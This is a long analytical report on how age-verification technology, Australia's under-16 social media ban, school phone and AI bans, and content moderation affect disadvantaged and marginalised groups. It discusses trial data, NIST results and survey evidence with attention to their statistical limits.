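| 20 | 1,174 | 96.0% | 4.0% |

The systems wrongly rejected about one in seven 16-year-olds, but they let in nearly three-quarters of 15-year-olds and a quarter of children under 13. They usually overestimated ages, which kept false rejections low but let in more of the children the limit was meant to keep out.

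The text beside this table gives different false rejection rates, 8.5% at age 16 and 2.6% at 17. These are close to the table's rates for 17 and 18, so the writers may have read the wrong columns. The table is more likely to be right, because its pass and rejection rates add up to 100% at each age. If it is, the text greatly understates how often the software wrongly rejects 16-year-olds.

The organisers also left two providers out of the table because their consistently poor results would have skewed it "unfairly". They did not say there whether those two stopped too many 16-year-olds or admitted too many 15-year-olds. If each had wrongly stopped 40% of 16-year-olds and run as many tests as the others, the average for all eight would have been about 20%. Leaving out weak products makes sense in a study of what the technology can achieve, but it makes the table a misleading forecast of what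 users will experience, because a 16-year-old cannot choose which company a platform hires.

The Age Check Certification Scheme's advice based on these figures is also doubtful. Because the systems consistently accepted more than 95% of people only from age 19, it concluded that platforms would need a pass mark of at least 19 to be reliable. A higher pass mark would keep out more 14- and 15-year-olds, but it would also stop far more 16- and 17-year-olds than the table shows. The 13.9% is therefore a minimum for any platform that uses the same software and adds a margin.

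### A fairness test based on average error

To check for bias, the trial grouped people by the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types from very fair to very dark. It combined the types into three pairs, calculated the average error in years for each pair, and divided each result by the average of the three.

| | Types 1–2 (lightest) | Types 3–4 | Types 5–6 (darkest) |
|---|---|---|---|
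| Tests | 10,665 | 10,107 | 2,268 |
| Average error in years | 2.55 | 2.60 | 3.01 |
| Ratio to the average | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.11 |
| Accuracy | 68.7% | 63.8% | 68.8% |

All three ratios lay between 0.80 and 1.25, so the Age Check Certification Scheme declared that the systems met the four-fifths rule and that there was "no significant evidence of adverse impact". It had also considered a stricter 1% limit on differences in error, which is mentioned in IEEE 2089.1, an international standard for online age checks. It found the standard's wording too ambiguous to apply. The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, but the trial applied it to ratios of average errors. Each ratio also divided a group's error by an average that included that group, which made the gap look smaller. The darkest group's error was 18% larger than the lightest group's.

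Average error is also the wrong measure for comparing groups, because it ignores whether the software guesses too high or too low. For example, two groups of people aged exactly 17 might face a pass mark of 16. In both groups the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.2 years, but the software guesses a year too old on average in one group and a year too young in the other. The average error is 1.9 years in both groups, so the ratio between them is 1.0, but the software wrongly stops 18% of the first group and 50% of the second. Groups should instead be compared by their false rejection rates at the pass mark a platform will use, because those rates measure how often each group is wrongly stopped.

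In the trial's chart, accuracy was lowest for the middle skin types, although their average error was close to that of the lightest group. The chart's text description gives slightly different accuracy figures, but the middle group is lowest there too. The organisers also reported that darker-skinned users were wrongly judged old enough more often, and acknowledged that examining admissions and rejections by skin tone could strengthen the fairness test. Hanaoka and colleagues call average error "not an appropriate metric" for deciding whether someone is above an age limit.

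### The dispute over Indigenous users

The Guardian analysed the trial's public data by ethnic background and found that face estimation was less accurate for Indigenous and south-east Asian people, according to *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update. The Guardian put the gap for Indigenous people at about seven percentage points. It also counted three failures in six document checks.

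Six checks are far too few to estimate a failure rate, since three failures are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The seven-point gap deserves more weight, but it is a gap in accuracy, which combines two errors, letting in people who are too young and keeping out people who are old enough. The gap would also pass the four-fifths rule unless the better-served group's accuracy were below 35%.

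In comments published by Biometric Update, Tony Allen, the trial's director, did not dispute the findings. Allen welcomed further analysis of the data, which the trial team had helped the journalists understand. "We did not report on every aspect of what could be derived," Allen said. Any large report leaves things out, and the organisers deserve credit for publishing the raw data, but neither point justifies publishing a reassuring result for skin tone while omitting a less reassuring one for background.

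The published report is more cautious about Indigenous users than about skin tone. It found no statistically significant evidence that the systems did worse for First Nations people, but it described the samples as inadequate, and a substantial gap could easily go undetected with so few people. Several vendors admitted that Indigenous people were underrepresented in their training data. One of them, Persona, did well with First Nations students in the school tests, so the size of any gap probably depends on the product.

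Hanaoka and colleagues give a reason to prefer the Guardian's approach. They expect face software to respond to features such as cheekbones, eyebrows and jaw shape as well as skin tone, so two groups with similar skin can get very different results. The NIST researchers sort people by region of birth instead, although that is also a rough stand-in for ethnicity.

### NIST's results by sex and region of birth

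The NIST tests use about eleven million photographs from US visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. The researchers know the region of birth for one set of photos, and NIST's *daon_001*, a report card for a single algorithm, lists the countries in each of six regions. The next table shows how often four algorithms estimated a 17-year-old's age as 25 or older, which would let the 17-year-old pass a "Challenge 25" check.

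| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 7% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Yoti (third version) | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1.2% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Innovatrics (second version) | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Neurotechnology (first version) | 39% | 24% | 12% | 76% | 36% | 6% |

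These failures to protect fall mostly on girls and on teenagers born in East Africa. They are not evidence that the same groups are wrongly stopped more often, because software that tends to guess too old for a group will usually let in more of its children and stop fewer of its adults. A newer result fits that pattern. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that Onfido's algorithm had a false rejection rate of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men, both among the two lowest NIST had recorded.

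Developers can shrink such gaps quickly, though not always for everyone. Neurotechnology's second algorithm mistook 12% of East African boys for 25-year-olds, down from 76%, while the rate for East Asian boys stayed at about 37%. *FATE*, a set of conference slides (Hanaoka, April 2025), gave average errors for groups by sex and birthplace, ranging from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. By February 2026 an algorithm from ROC had an average error of 2.5 years for West African men, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. NIST's May 2026 update included algorithms from Innovatrics and Cognitec with smaller errors for East African women than the companies' earlier ones. These results are good evidence of progress, but most of them measure average error, so they cannot show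 by themselves that false rejections have become more equal.

Raising the pass mark can widen these gaps in relative terms. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the algorithm that Cognitec submitted in April 2026, because the UK Home Office had hired the company to help judge the ages of asylum seekers. With a pass mark of 18, the software was more than twice as likely to mistake a West African 16-year-old for an adult as an Eastern European one. With a pass mark of 24, it was more than ten times as likely.

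The margin lowers the risk for West African children too, even though the ratio between groups grows. Suppose the software mistakes 55% of the children in one group and 25% in another for adults at a pass mark of 18, and the estimates in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.6 years. At a pass mark of 24, the rates drop to about 1.5% and 0.14%. The ratio rises from about two to ten, while the difference shrinks from 30 percentage points to a little over one. Most people in both groups would prefer the higher pass mark. Cognitec replied, in Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies*, that every algorithm NIST tests shows demographic differences and that its own are low for its level of accuracy.

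NIST's results cannot settle the Australian dispute, because their six birth regions include South-East Asia but not Australia, and the photographs come from US officials rather than from teenagers using their phones in poor light. Photo quality greatly affects accuracy. Cognitec's algorithm mistook more than a third of 16-year-olds for adults in good office photographs and more than two-thirds in webcam pictures from the border.

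Disability is a larger gap in the evidence. The Australian trial reported results by age, gender and skin tone, and NIST reports them by age, sex, region of birth and whether people wore glasses. In NIST's first round of tests, four of six algorithms made larger errors when people wore glasses. Neither set of results shows how often the software wrongly stops people with, for example, a facial difference or Down syndrome.

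A small test suggests that an error could be a lasting burden. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself nearly every day since 2000, and NIST ran 1,991 of the pictures through each algorithm. The estimates were typically about five years too high, often throughout the period, and varied by one to three years from day to day, depending on the algorithm. Someone close to the pass mark might therefore get through by trying again the next day, but a person whose estimates are always too low would fail repeatedly, probably at every service that uses similar software.

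### People without documents

Face scans and identity documents are the usual backups for each other. The Age Check Certification Scheme recommends age estimation partly because, it says, First Nations people, recent migrants and younger users are less likely to hold official credentials. Accepting either method shuts out fewer people than accepting only one.

In the trial, document checks from 24 providers were right about 97% of the time for mystery shoppers. But the Age Check Certification Scheme found that people in remote and very remote communities still have trouble getting access because they lack basic credentials and internet connections. Some providers accept records issued by a community or enrol people in person. Checking children's exact ages is difficult everywhere because these systems can use few reliable records, and the organisers suggested secure links to school or health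 data.

Suppose a face scan wrongly stops 13.9% of one group, as in the Australian results, and 6% of the group has no photo ID, in line with Ofcom's estimate for British 16- and 17-year-olds. If the two are unrelated, 0.8% of the group can pass neither check. If the scan wrongly stops 21% of another group, and 30% of that group has no ID, 6.3% can pass neither.

If the platform adds a large safety margin, raising its pass mark until the scan stops 80% of both groups, 4.8% of the first group and 24% of the second cannot get in. This gap comes entirely from differences in who owns a document, because the scan stops both groups at the same rate. The UK's plan for a pass mark above 18 therefore makes the ownership of documents, and the alternatives for people without them, at least as important as the fairness of the software.

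### Age checks for chatbots

ChatGPT infers age from behaviour, and no public test like NIST's covers that method. When OpenAI introduced the system in January 2026, it described the signals used and said that ChatGPT would default to the teenage version when the age estimate was uncertain, but it gave no error rates. To judge the system, outsiders would need at least the share of adults it treats as teenagers and the share of teenagers it treats as adults, both broken down by group.

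The signals used to estimate age could produce more errors for some groups than for others. The system might misjudge adults who are active on weekday afternoons because illness, disability or unemployment keeps them at home, or recent migrants with short account histories. Both possibilities are guesses, but OpenAI could test them by asking volunteers whose age it has verified to report their circumstances. Adults whom the system misjudges have to rely on the selfie or ID fallback.

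Mistaking an adult for a minor does more harm on some services than on others. An adult whom ChatGPT misjudges can still use a more restricted version of the chatbot. Character.AI, where people talk to invented personalities, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s the following month and limit them to two hours a day until then. It planned to identify minors with its own model and checks by Persona. A lonely 19-year-old whom the system takes for 17 loses the main thing the service offers until another check succeeds. If the restriction protects vulnerable teenagers from harmful attachments, the people it helps most may be much like that 19-year-old, but two years younger.

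Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in the United States in October 2025. In its original form, the bill would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to check the age of every user, including those who already have accounts. Typing in a date of birth would not be enough. Companies would also have to make their chatbots disclose that they are not human, and could face fines of up to $100,000 for offences such as encouraging a minor to commit suicide.

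Supporters include parents who blame chatbots for their children's deaths and argue that companies have had their chance to act voluntarily. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that the bill would make everyone hand over an ID or a face scan to use an ordinary tool, and that people without documents would lose access. The two sides are partly talking about different users. The parents are concerned about teenagers who form intense relationships with companion chatbots, while the critics' objection is strongest for general chatbots that people use for work, study or information. A law covering only companion chatbots would keep most of the protection the parents want and spare many adults the check.

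If Congress has not passed the bill by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. New York's requirement for an age-check method that does not rely on government ID takes effect on 1 January 2027, but if that method is a face scan, it will leave out anyone whose face the software reads badly.

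## Studies of age bans and school bans in force

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025. It has let researchers study how platforms use age checks and what happens to the people the checks stop, which a trial of the checks' accuracy cannot show. Platforms face fines of up to A$49.5 million if they do not take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The law sets no penalty for children or parents. *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, the plan for the official evaluation, cites an early estimate that the ban would affect about 1.19 million young people.

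The ban applies only to accounts, so a 13-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in. The eSafety Commissioner, the regulator that enforces the law, initially listed ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The ban does not cover messaging apps such as WhatsApp.

### Three months into Australia's ban

The regulator is also running the main evaluation, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its academic partner. It surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each in the weeks before the ban, then surveyed about a quarter of the families again in March and April 2026. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers from both surveys for the 803 children who were still under 16.

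| | Before the ban | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Parent unaware of the child's social media use (children who used it) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About seven in ten of the children who had an account before the ban still had one afterwards. Of those, half said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% said their account listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said a check had got their age wrong. The last figure fits the Australian trial's finding that face estimation let in most 15-year-olds. Only 7% had used a VPN, a service that can make a user appear to be in another country. eSafety blames the platforms for the ban's small effect, and these answers largely support that view.

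The children's self-reported sleep, self-esteem, distress and general wellbeing did not change. However, an average across all 803 children can hide effects on the 13% who went from having an account to having none. If wellbeing had dropped by 5 points on a 100-point scale for each of them and stayed the same for everyone else, the average would have fallen by only 0.65 points. A benefit of the same size would be equally hard to detect.

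Children reported milder effects than they had predicted. Before the ban, 44% expected it to affect them badly and 19% expected it to do them good. Three months later, 20% reported a bad effect, 12% a good one and 65% none. Those who were worse off mostly described difficulty keeping in touch. Some children had worried about losing contact with relatives overseas, and one teenager with a job used Snapchat to swap shifts. Children of migrants and children who work may therefore lose things that most of their classmates would not miss, but the survey did not count either group.

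The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the ban's effect from other changes. The first survey fell near the end of the Australian school year and the second in term time, which eSafety suggests may be why children reported doing more homework. The season might also explain some of the rise in messaging. The follow-up included 218 teenagers aged 16 or over, whom the ban does not cover. Comparing them with the younger children would have given some idea of how much the season mattered, but the analysis left them out.

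Among 10- to 12-year-olds who used social media, the share whose parents did not know rose from 35% to 49%. Among girls of all ages, it rose from 20% to 33%. Parents may have assumed that the law was keeping their children off social media, or children may have started hiding their accounts. A child who receives abuse on an account that nobody at home knows about will find it harder to ask for help.

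### When only some children lose their accounts

A partly enforced ban can hurt the children it reaches more than a fully enforced one would. If a platform closes one girl's account but not her friends', she loses the group chat, whereas if it closes all their accounts, the group can move to WhatsApp together. One teenager in eSafety's survey complained of missing out "just because I follow the rules". A parent described a 14-year-old who left Snapchat when the law took effect, enjoyed the break, and then went back because friends were still there.

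Other children felt some relief. The share who agreed that children without social media are missing out fell from 43% to 36%. This relief could grow if enforcement improved, because fewer people would still be on social media. The early results are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a strict ban, whether good or bad.

More Australians aged about 10 to 24 would probably welcome strict enforcement of the social media ban than one might expect. Dudley-Nicholson's *More young people like social media ban than oppose it* reports a survey of more than 1,000 young people by the education company Year13. Supporters outnumbered opponents overall, but more than half of those directly affected opposed the ban.

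### A comparison at the sixteenth birthday

In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), a team led by the University of Newcastle in New South Wales, tried to solve the problem of the missing comparison group. They recruited 436 teenagers aged 12 to 16 before the ban and surveyed 408 of them again about three months after it began. They used *regression discontinuity*, which relies on teenagers just under 16 being much like those just over 16, except that the ban covers only the younger group. If the ban works, social media use should jump at age 16.

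The study found no clear jump in daily social media use at age 16. The estimated difference in the share of teenagers using it daily was 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 92 points to a rise of 83. That range includes almost any effect the ban could have had, so the result is not evidence that the ban did nothing. Only 87 teenagers were close enough to their sixteenth birthday for this calculation, and the team had planned the study to detect a gap of 45 points, which would have required a very effective ban.

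The simpler figures suggest a modest effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. It barely changed among 12- and 13-year-olds, going from 51% to 49%. More than 85% of the under-16s still used a restricted platform, about the same as in the official survey.

The two studies give different impressions of what children did instead. Looking back, 23% to 40% of the Newcastle teenagers, depending on age, said they now spent less time with AI companions, and only 8% to 12% said more. eSafety surveyed the same children before and after the ban and found no change in how often they used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. Its method is usually more reliable, since people remember their past habits badly. Neither study supports the fear that the ban has pushed large numbers of teenagers towards chatbots.

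### Children the surveys could not compare

None of this shows whether marginalized children lost more than others. Of the 803 children in the official study, 11 were trans or gender diverse, so one child's answer would move that group's result by nine percentage points. The full follow-up sample, which includes the older teenagers, had 54 First Nations children, and its published profile omits the number of disabled children. eSafety postponed analysis of children who are First Nations, disabled, LGBTIQ+, remote, or from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds until it has larger samples.

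That is sensible for trans children, but less so for others. The follow-up sample had 224 children from regional and remote areas and 145 from the most disadvantaged fifth of areas, enough for a rough comparison of, say, how many lost an account and how many felt worse off. This comparison could have missed a moderate gap, but it would probably have revealed a very large one.

The three-month survey also left out most of the harm the ban is supposed to prevent. It asked about problematic use, such as going without sleep to stay online, but left bullying and harmful content to the six-month survey. The regulator collected those answers in June and July 2026, but no report on them had appeared by early December. The twelve-month survey was due in November and December. According to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation*, the government's review of the law will begin in 2027. Britain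 plans to start its own ban in March 2027, possibly before there are published official figures on how the Australian ban affects disabled or LGBTQ children.

The Newcastle study has the same gap. It included six non-binary teenagers, 27 First Nations teenagers and nine whose families mainly spoke a language other than English at home, but it did not report disability or sexual orientation. Participants needed their parents' consent and enough English to complete the survey. Those rules are normal in research with children, but they tend to leave out gay 14-year-olds who haven't told their parents and recent migrants who depend on an app in another language.

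The ban may make such teenagers even harder to find. O'Dea, McKenzie and Torok (2026) point out in *How Australia's social media minimum age law may reshape research recruitment* that researchers often recruit 13- to 15-year-olds through social media adverts. Without these adverts, they will rely more on schools, parents and other gatekeepers, which could make samples less diverse and reduce participants' privacy. A team studying how the ban affects isolated teenagers would now do better to recruit through youth services and clinics, and to ask ethics committees whether mature teenagers may consent for themselves.

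### Disabled young people

The May 2026 survey by the disability organisation CYDA is the only one aimed at disabled young people, and its results are much worse. Its 118 respondents were 23 disabled children under 16, 42 disabled people aged 16 to 25, and 53 parents or carers. According to CYDA, 48% of the under-16s had trouble keeping in touch with friends or other people who support them, 38% were lonely or isolated, and 38% felt cut off from their community and from information. None felt safer because of the ban, and a third thought the internet had become less safe.

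These figures come from very few children. The percentages fit 21 answers better than 23, so 48% probably means ten children. CYDA doesn't explain how it found them, so it is safest to treat them as a convenience sample of people who were easy to reach or volunteered. People with a grievance are more likely to answer a disability organisation's survey about a law it has criticised. If one disabled child in ten had lost touch with friends, and those children were eight times as likely to answer as the others, nearly half of the respondents would report losing touch.

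The official survey, in which 20% reported a bad effect, is not a fair comparison either, because it asked a different question and 95% of the disabled children still used social media in some way. The survey of disabled children is good evidence that some of them feel cut off, but weak evidence of how many do, and it has no comparison group of other children the same age. The six-month official data could provide one if they include disability status.

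The ban is not supposed to apply to people aged 16 to 25, so their answers concern a different cost. In this group, 76% reported problems proving their age, and 24% (about ten people, if all 42 answered) could not use social media as a result. Even among 16-year-olds, face scans in the government's trial wrongly stopped only 14% before any second check. A rate of 24% after every fallback would be far higher, but volunteers who had failed a check had a strong reason to respond. To find the real rate, a researcher could ask a random sample of disabled and non-disabled people of the same ages to open an account, then count how many gave up.

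One of the survey's respondents also described a loss of protection. Children without accounts watch YouTube logged out, so the site cannot tailor its recommendations to them and their parents cannot apply controls. This may affect many children, since a tenth of those in the official study had gone from having an account to using restricted platforms without one. This loss could matter more for a child with an intellectual disability whose parents had spent time setting up the account.

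### Friendship and abuse on the same platforms

Both sides of the argument seem strongest for LGBTQ teenagers. Before the ban, Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2025) argued in *Queer youth at risk of losing mental health support access* that it could widen existing mental health inequality because young LGBTQ Australians look for support and community online. Monash Lens' *Under-16 social media ban abandons LGBTIQA+ and marginalised youth* went further and described them as cut off from 10 December. That was probably an overstatement, at least for the first few months, because most of the children in the official survey who had an account before the ban still had one three months later.

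Minus18, an Australian organisation for LGBTQ youth, found that more than 90% of the queer young people it surveyed had made queer friends with the help of social media. In AAP's *Queer youth seek connection in wake of social media ban*, Minus18's general manager, Adrian Murdoch, called the ban's impact mixed and inconsistent. He said many young people had kept in touch through existing channels, but others had moved to unmonitored spaces and might not ask for help there for fear of getting into trouble. Minus18 responded by opening a free, moderated server for 13- to 19-year-olds on Discord, a chat service not among the ten listed platforms.

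Rural teenagers may have fewer alternatives to social media. Commissioner for Children and Young People WA's *Social ban cuts LGBTIQA+ kids off from support networks* argues this about towns with no LGBTQ youth group or queer-friendly counsellor. It is an opinion piece, but a US survey supports its premise. Hopelab and the Born This Way Foundation's *Without It, I Wouldn't Be Here* (2025) found that rural LGBTQ young people felt much better supported online than by people around them. The survey shows how much they could lose, but it doesn't measure the effects of the Australian ban. The 224 regional and remote children in the official evaluation are the most promising source on those effects so far.

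The same teenagers also face more hostility online. *Out Online* (2013), a US survey of more than 5,000 pupils by the education charity GLSEN and its partners, found that 42% of LGBT pupils said they had been bullied or harassed online, compared with 15% of other pupils. It also found that 50% of LGBT pupils had at least one close friend they had met online, compared with 19% of other pupils. The survey is old, and teenagers use different platforms now, but it shows that a group that depends more on online contact can also face more abuse there.

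Figures for Australia are less useful here. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026) cites a government-commissioned study in which about 70% of children aged 10 to 15 on social media had seen harmful content, more than half had experienced cyberbullying, and about 14% had experienced grooming. The paper does not break these figures down by group. Minus18's survey of LGBTQ people aged 13 to 25 found that about 90% had experienced bullying, harassment or violence because of their identity, while the Shepparton News gives Minus18's figure for high school students as two-thirds. Neither figure separates online abuse from abuse at school. If much of it happens at school, bullied teenagers have more need of friends elsewhere, and the figures support critics of the ban as much as its defenders.

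Whether a ban leaves such a teenager better off depends on what it removes. Australia's ban restricts accounts, which people need to send messages, post and follow one another, but teenagers can still watch public videos without one. It therefore reduces contact with friends and bullies more than exposure to harmful content. Classmates can continue a friendship, or a bullying campaign, on WhatsApp because they have one another's phone numbers. A gay teenager in a small town who has not yet met another gay person has no such contact to message. I expect the ban to do the most damage to new friendships among isolated teenagers. Researchers could test this by asking isolated and other teenagers how many new friends they made before and after the ban.

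Evidence that the ban protects mental health is weak. In *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) surveyed 365 children aged 10 to 15 in the six weeks before it started. Those who had begun using social media younger had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, but age of first use accounted for only 5% of the variation in anxiety and 3% in depression. Anxious children may also turn to social media earlier, so the link doesn't prove harm. Three-quarters of the users planned to continue after the ban. Plans to comply were not clearly related to symptoms, so there is no sign that the ban would reach the most troubled children first. The participants were mostly well-off and urban.

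### News and political communication

Social media bans can also reduce young people's access to news. *Social media ban* (2026) reports a February survey of 1,027 Australians aged 10 to 17. Three in five under-16s saw no meaningful change in their access to social media, and one in four were significantly affected. Half of those significantly affected, or about one under-16 in eight, said they were getting less news. The effect was largest for young people who had few other news sources. Two in five of the whole sample got no formal news except through social media.

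The result is a good example of how the same restriction takes more from people who have no substitute. A teenager whose parents watch the evening news misses little news without Instagram, while one whose family follows the news from another country in another language may have no similar source in English. However, a narrow news diet is not the same as poverty or disadvantage, and the published summary does not break down the result by income, language or region.

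The legal challenge also centres on access to political information. On 3 and 4 November 2026 the High Court, Australia's highest court, heard cases from the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group, and from Reddit. Both argue that the law restricts political communication, which the constitution implicitly protects. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that two 15-year-olds were plaintiffs until their side withdrew them because they could have been liable for costs if they lost. The government told the court that the ban was a "modest" step to reduce harm, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026). The court had published no ruling by early December.

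France's highest court struck down a similar law, which would have applied to under-15s from January 2027 (Collings, 2026, *French Top Court Gets It Right*). Researchers therefore have one fewer ban to compare with Australia's. In June, the Australian government announced that it was considering a stricter law because so many children had kept their accounts. If that law goes ahead, the costs and benefits that the early surveys could hardly detect should become easier to measure.

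### Phone bans in schools

Schools have restricted phones for much longer than any country has restricted social media, and researchers have compared the effects on different groups of pupils. The best-known study is *Ill Communication* (Beland and Murphy, 2016). The two economists asked secondary schools in four English cities when they had banned phones, then linked the answers to exam results. Because the bans began in different years, Beland and Murphy could compare how results changed at a school after its ban with how they changed over the same period at schools that still allowed phones.

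Across 91 schools, results at age 16 rose by 6.4% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' results are spread. The lowest-achieving quarter of pupils gained 14.2% of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 20th percentile to about the 24th. The highest-achieving quarter had no measurable gain. Pupils who qualified for free school meals and those with special educational needs also gained more than others.

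This is good evidence that a uniform restriction can help disadvantaged people most. The likely reason is that pupils who already struggle to concentrate lose the most to distraction. However, a head teacher who bans phones may also tighten discipline in other ways at the same time, and the data end in 2013, before phones took up as much of teenagers' time as they do now.

Later studies differ on the size of the benefit. *The Impact of Banning Mobile Phones in Swedish Secondary Schools* (Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors, 2020) used a similar method and found no effect on pupils' results, ruling out even small gains. *Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health* (Abrahamsson, 2024) found that bans in Norwegian middle schools reduced bullying and improved girls' grades, with the largest gains among girls from poorer families. Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared strict and permissive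 phone rules across 30 English schools. Pupils at the strict schools used their phones less during the school day, but their total phone use and mental wellbeing were no different.

The study with the strongest design is *Removing Phones from Classrooms Improves Academic Performance* (Sungu, Choudhury and Bjerre-Nielsen, 2025), a randomised trial with nearly 17,000 students at Indian colleges. Collecting phones before class raised grades by 8.6% of a standard deviation on average, and lower-performing students gained more. Because phone collection was assigned at random, the gains can't be explained by better-run institutions choosing to ban phones. Studies may disagree partly because enforcement differs, since collecting every phone at the door achieves more than a rule that pupils can ignore.

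Strict enforcement also has costs. Florida passed a law in 2023 that banned phones during lessons, and one large urban school district extended its ban to the whole school day. *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) compares schools in that district where phone use had been high with schools where it had been lower, since the ban should have changed more in the high-use schools. Suspensions rose significantly in the first year, especially among Black students, and then began to fall. Test scores improved significantly in the second year. Unexcused absences also fell, which may explain much of the improvement in scores.

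The pupils harmed by this ban were therefore not always the ones who benefited. A final-year pupil suspended in the ban's first year lost days of teaching and never saw the gains. The study shows unequal punishment but not its cause. Black students may have kept using their phones more often, or staff may have been quicker to punish them for the same behaviour. Comparing confiscation records with phone activity in the same classrooms would help show which. If staff discretion is the problem, a fixed penalty might help, as universal testing did for gifted children in another Florida district.

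New York State tried to prevent this kind of harm when it required schools to restrict phones from the 2025–26 school year. Its law forbids schools to suspend pupils solely for using a phone. The law makes exceptions for managing a health condition, for translation and for pupils who care for family members, and it protects access written into a disabled pupil's education plan. From September 2026, each district must publish a yearly report on whom it disciplined, with an analysis of differences between demographic groups. A district that finds a statistically significant disparity must include a plan for reducing it. These reports could show early whether the Florida pattern is repeating, but they will not measure whether pupils learned more.

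### Bans on AI in schools

In September 2026 the two largest US school districts restricted pupils' use of generative AI. New York City banned it for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). Pupils who use a chatbot to write essays lose a shortcut, but pupils with dyslexia may lose a tool that reads pages aloud and simplifies the wording, and recent immigrants may lose a translator that also answers questions.

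Federal law protects these two pupils differently, whatever exemptions the districts write. Under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, the team planning a disabled pupil's education must consider whether the pupil needs assistive technology, and the school must provide what the plan requires. A district rule cannot override the plan, so a pupil with dyslexia whose plan includes an AI reading tool should be able to keep it. Pupils learning English have a right to "appropriate action" against language barriers under a 1974 law, but the law does not guarantee them any particular tool, and most have no individual plan. A teacher who wants to let one of them use a chatbot would need an explicit exemption from the ban.

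Plans also favour families who know how to get them. In *Need Extra Time on Tests? It Helps to Have Cash* (2019), Goldstein and Patel of The New York Times found that high school students in the richest districts were about twice as likely as the national average to have a 504 plan, which provides adjustments for a disability outside special education. If the same holds for AI tools, a poor pupil with undiagnosed dyslexia will lose more from a restriction than a richer classmate with the same difficulty. A district could prevent this by letting everyone use a short list of reading and translation tools, though some pupils would then use them to avoid reading or writing for themselves.

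There are no outcome data yet. Pupils next sit annual state tests in spring 2027, and even those scores may miss some of the harm, because a pupil who could not follow lessons without a translator may look like a pupil with weak English. Researchers will have better data than they had in Australia, because US districts already record test scores alongside disability, English-learner status and family income. Researchers could therefore compare districts that ban AI with similar districts that still allow it, without a new survey of the groups most at risk.

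## Removal records, surveys and testimony from social media

Social media companies record every post they remove, but unlike school districts they often don't know their users' race, gender identity or disability, and they don't publish removals by group. Most evidence about whose posts are removed therefore comes from asking users. The rest comes from the few times outsiders have seen a company's internal data.

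### Trans, Black and conservative users in the United States

The best-known survey is by Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021). They asked 909 American adults whether a platform had taken down any of their content or an account in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with". They recruited extra trans people, other LGBTQ people, people of colour and conservatives so that they could compare groups.

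| Group | Had content removed | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Politically moderate | 25% | 10% |

The gap for trans people remained large after the team adjusted for age, race, politics, income and education. Black participants lost accounts more often than white participants (16% versus 10%), but the difference in removed posts could have been due to chance. LGBQ people who were not trans did not report clearly more removals than straight people, and income made almost no difference.

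The team then analysed written answers from 207 people in the three groups that reported the most removals, to find out what they had lost. Some belonged to more than one group.

| Kind of content removed | Conservative (70) | Transgender (66) | Black (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed as adult content although it followed the rules | 2.9% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men or white people | 1.4% | 15.2% | 7.0% |
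| Posts about racism or racial justice | 1.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| Clear misinformation | 20.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Adult content that broke the rules | 14.3% | 4.5% | 11.0% |

Haimson and colleagues conclude that trans and Black users mostly had permitted or borderline posts about their own lives removed, while conservatives mostly had posts removed that broke the rules. Tumblr removed one trans participant's selfie, although their chest was taped in a way the site allowed. Facebook removed another's link to an educational blog about genital surgery, although it permits nudity in that context. It also removed a conservative participant's post that said "I hate LGBT" and banned him for 30 days.

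The table supports this for trans users and conservatives, but less clearly for Black users, who had rule-breaking adult content removed about as often as posts about racism. The researchers compared each person's description of their posts with the platform's rules without seeing the posts, and people tend to describe their own posts favorably. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) cites the survey as showing that moderation systems are biased against Black and trans creators, but self-reports can't establish that.

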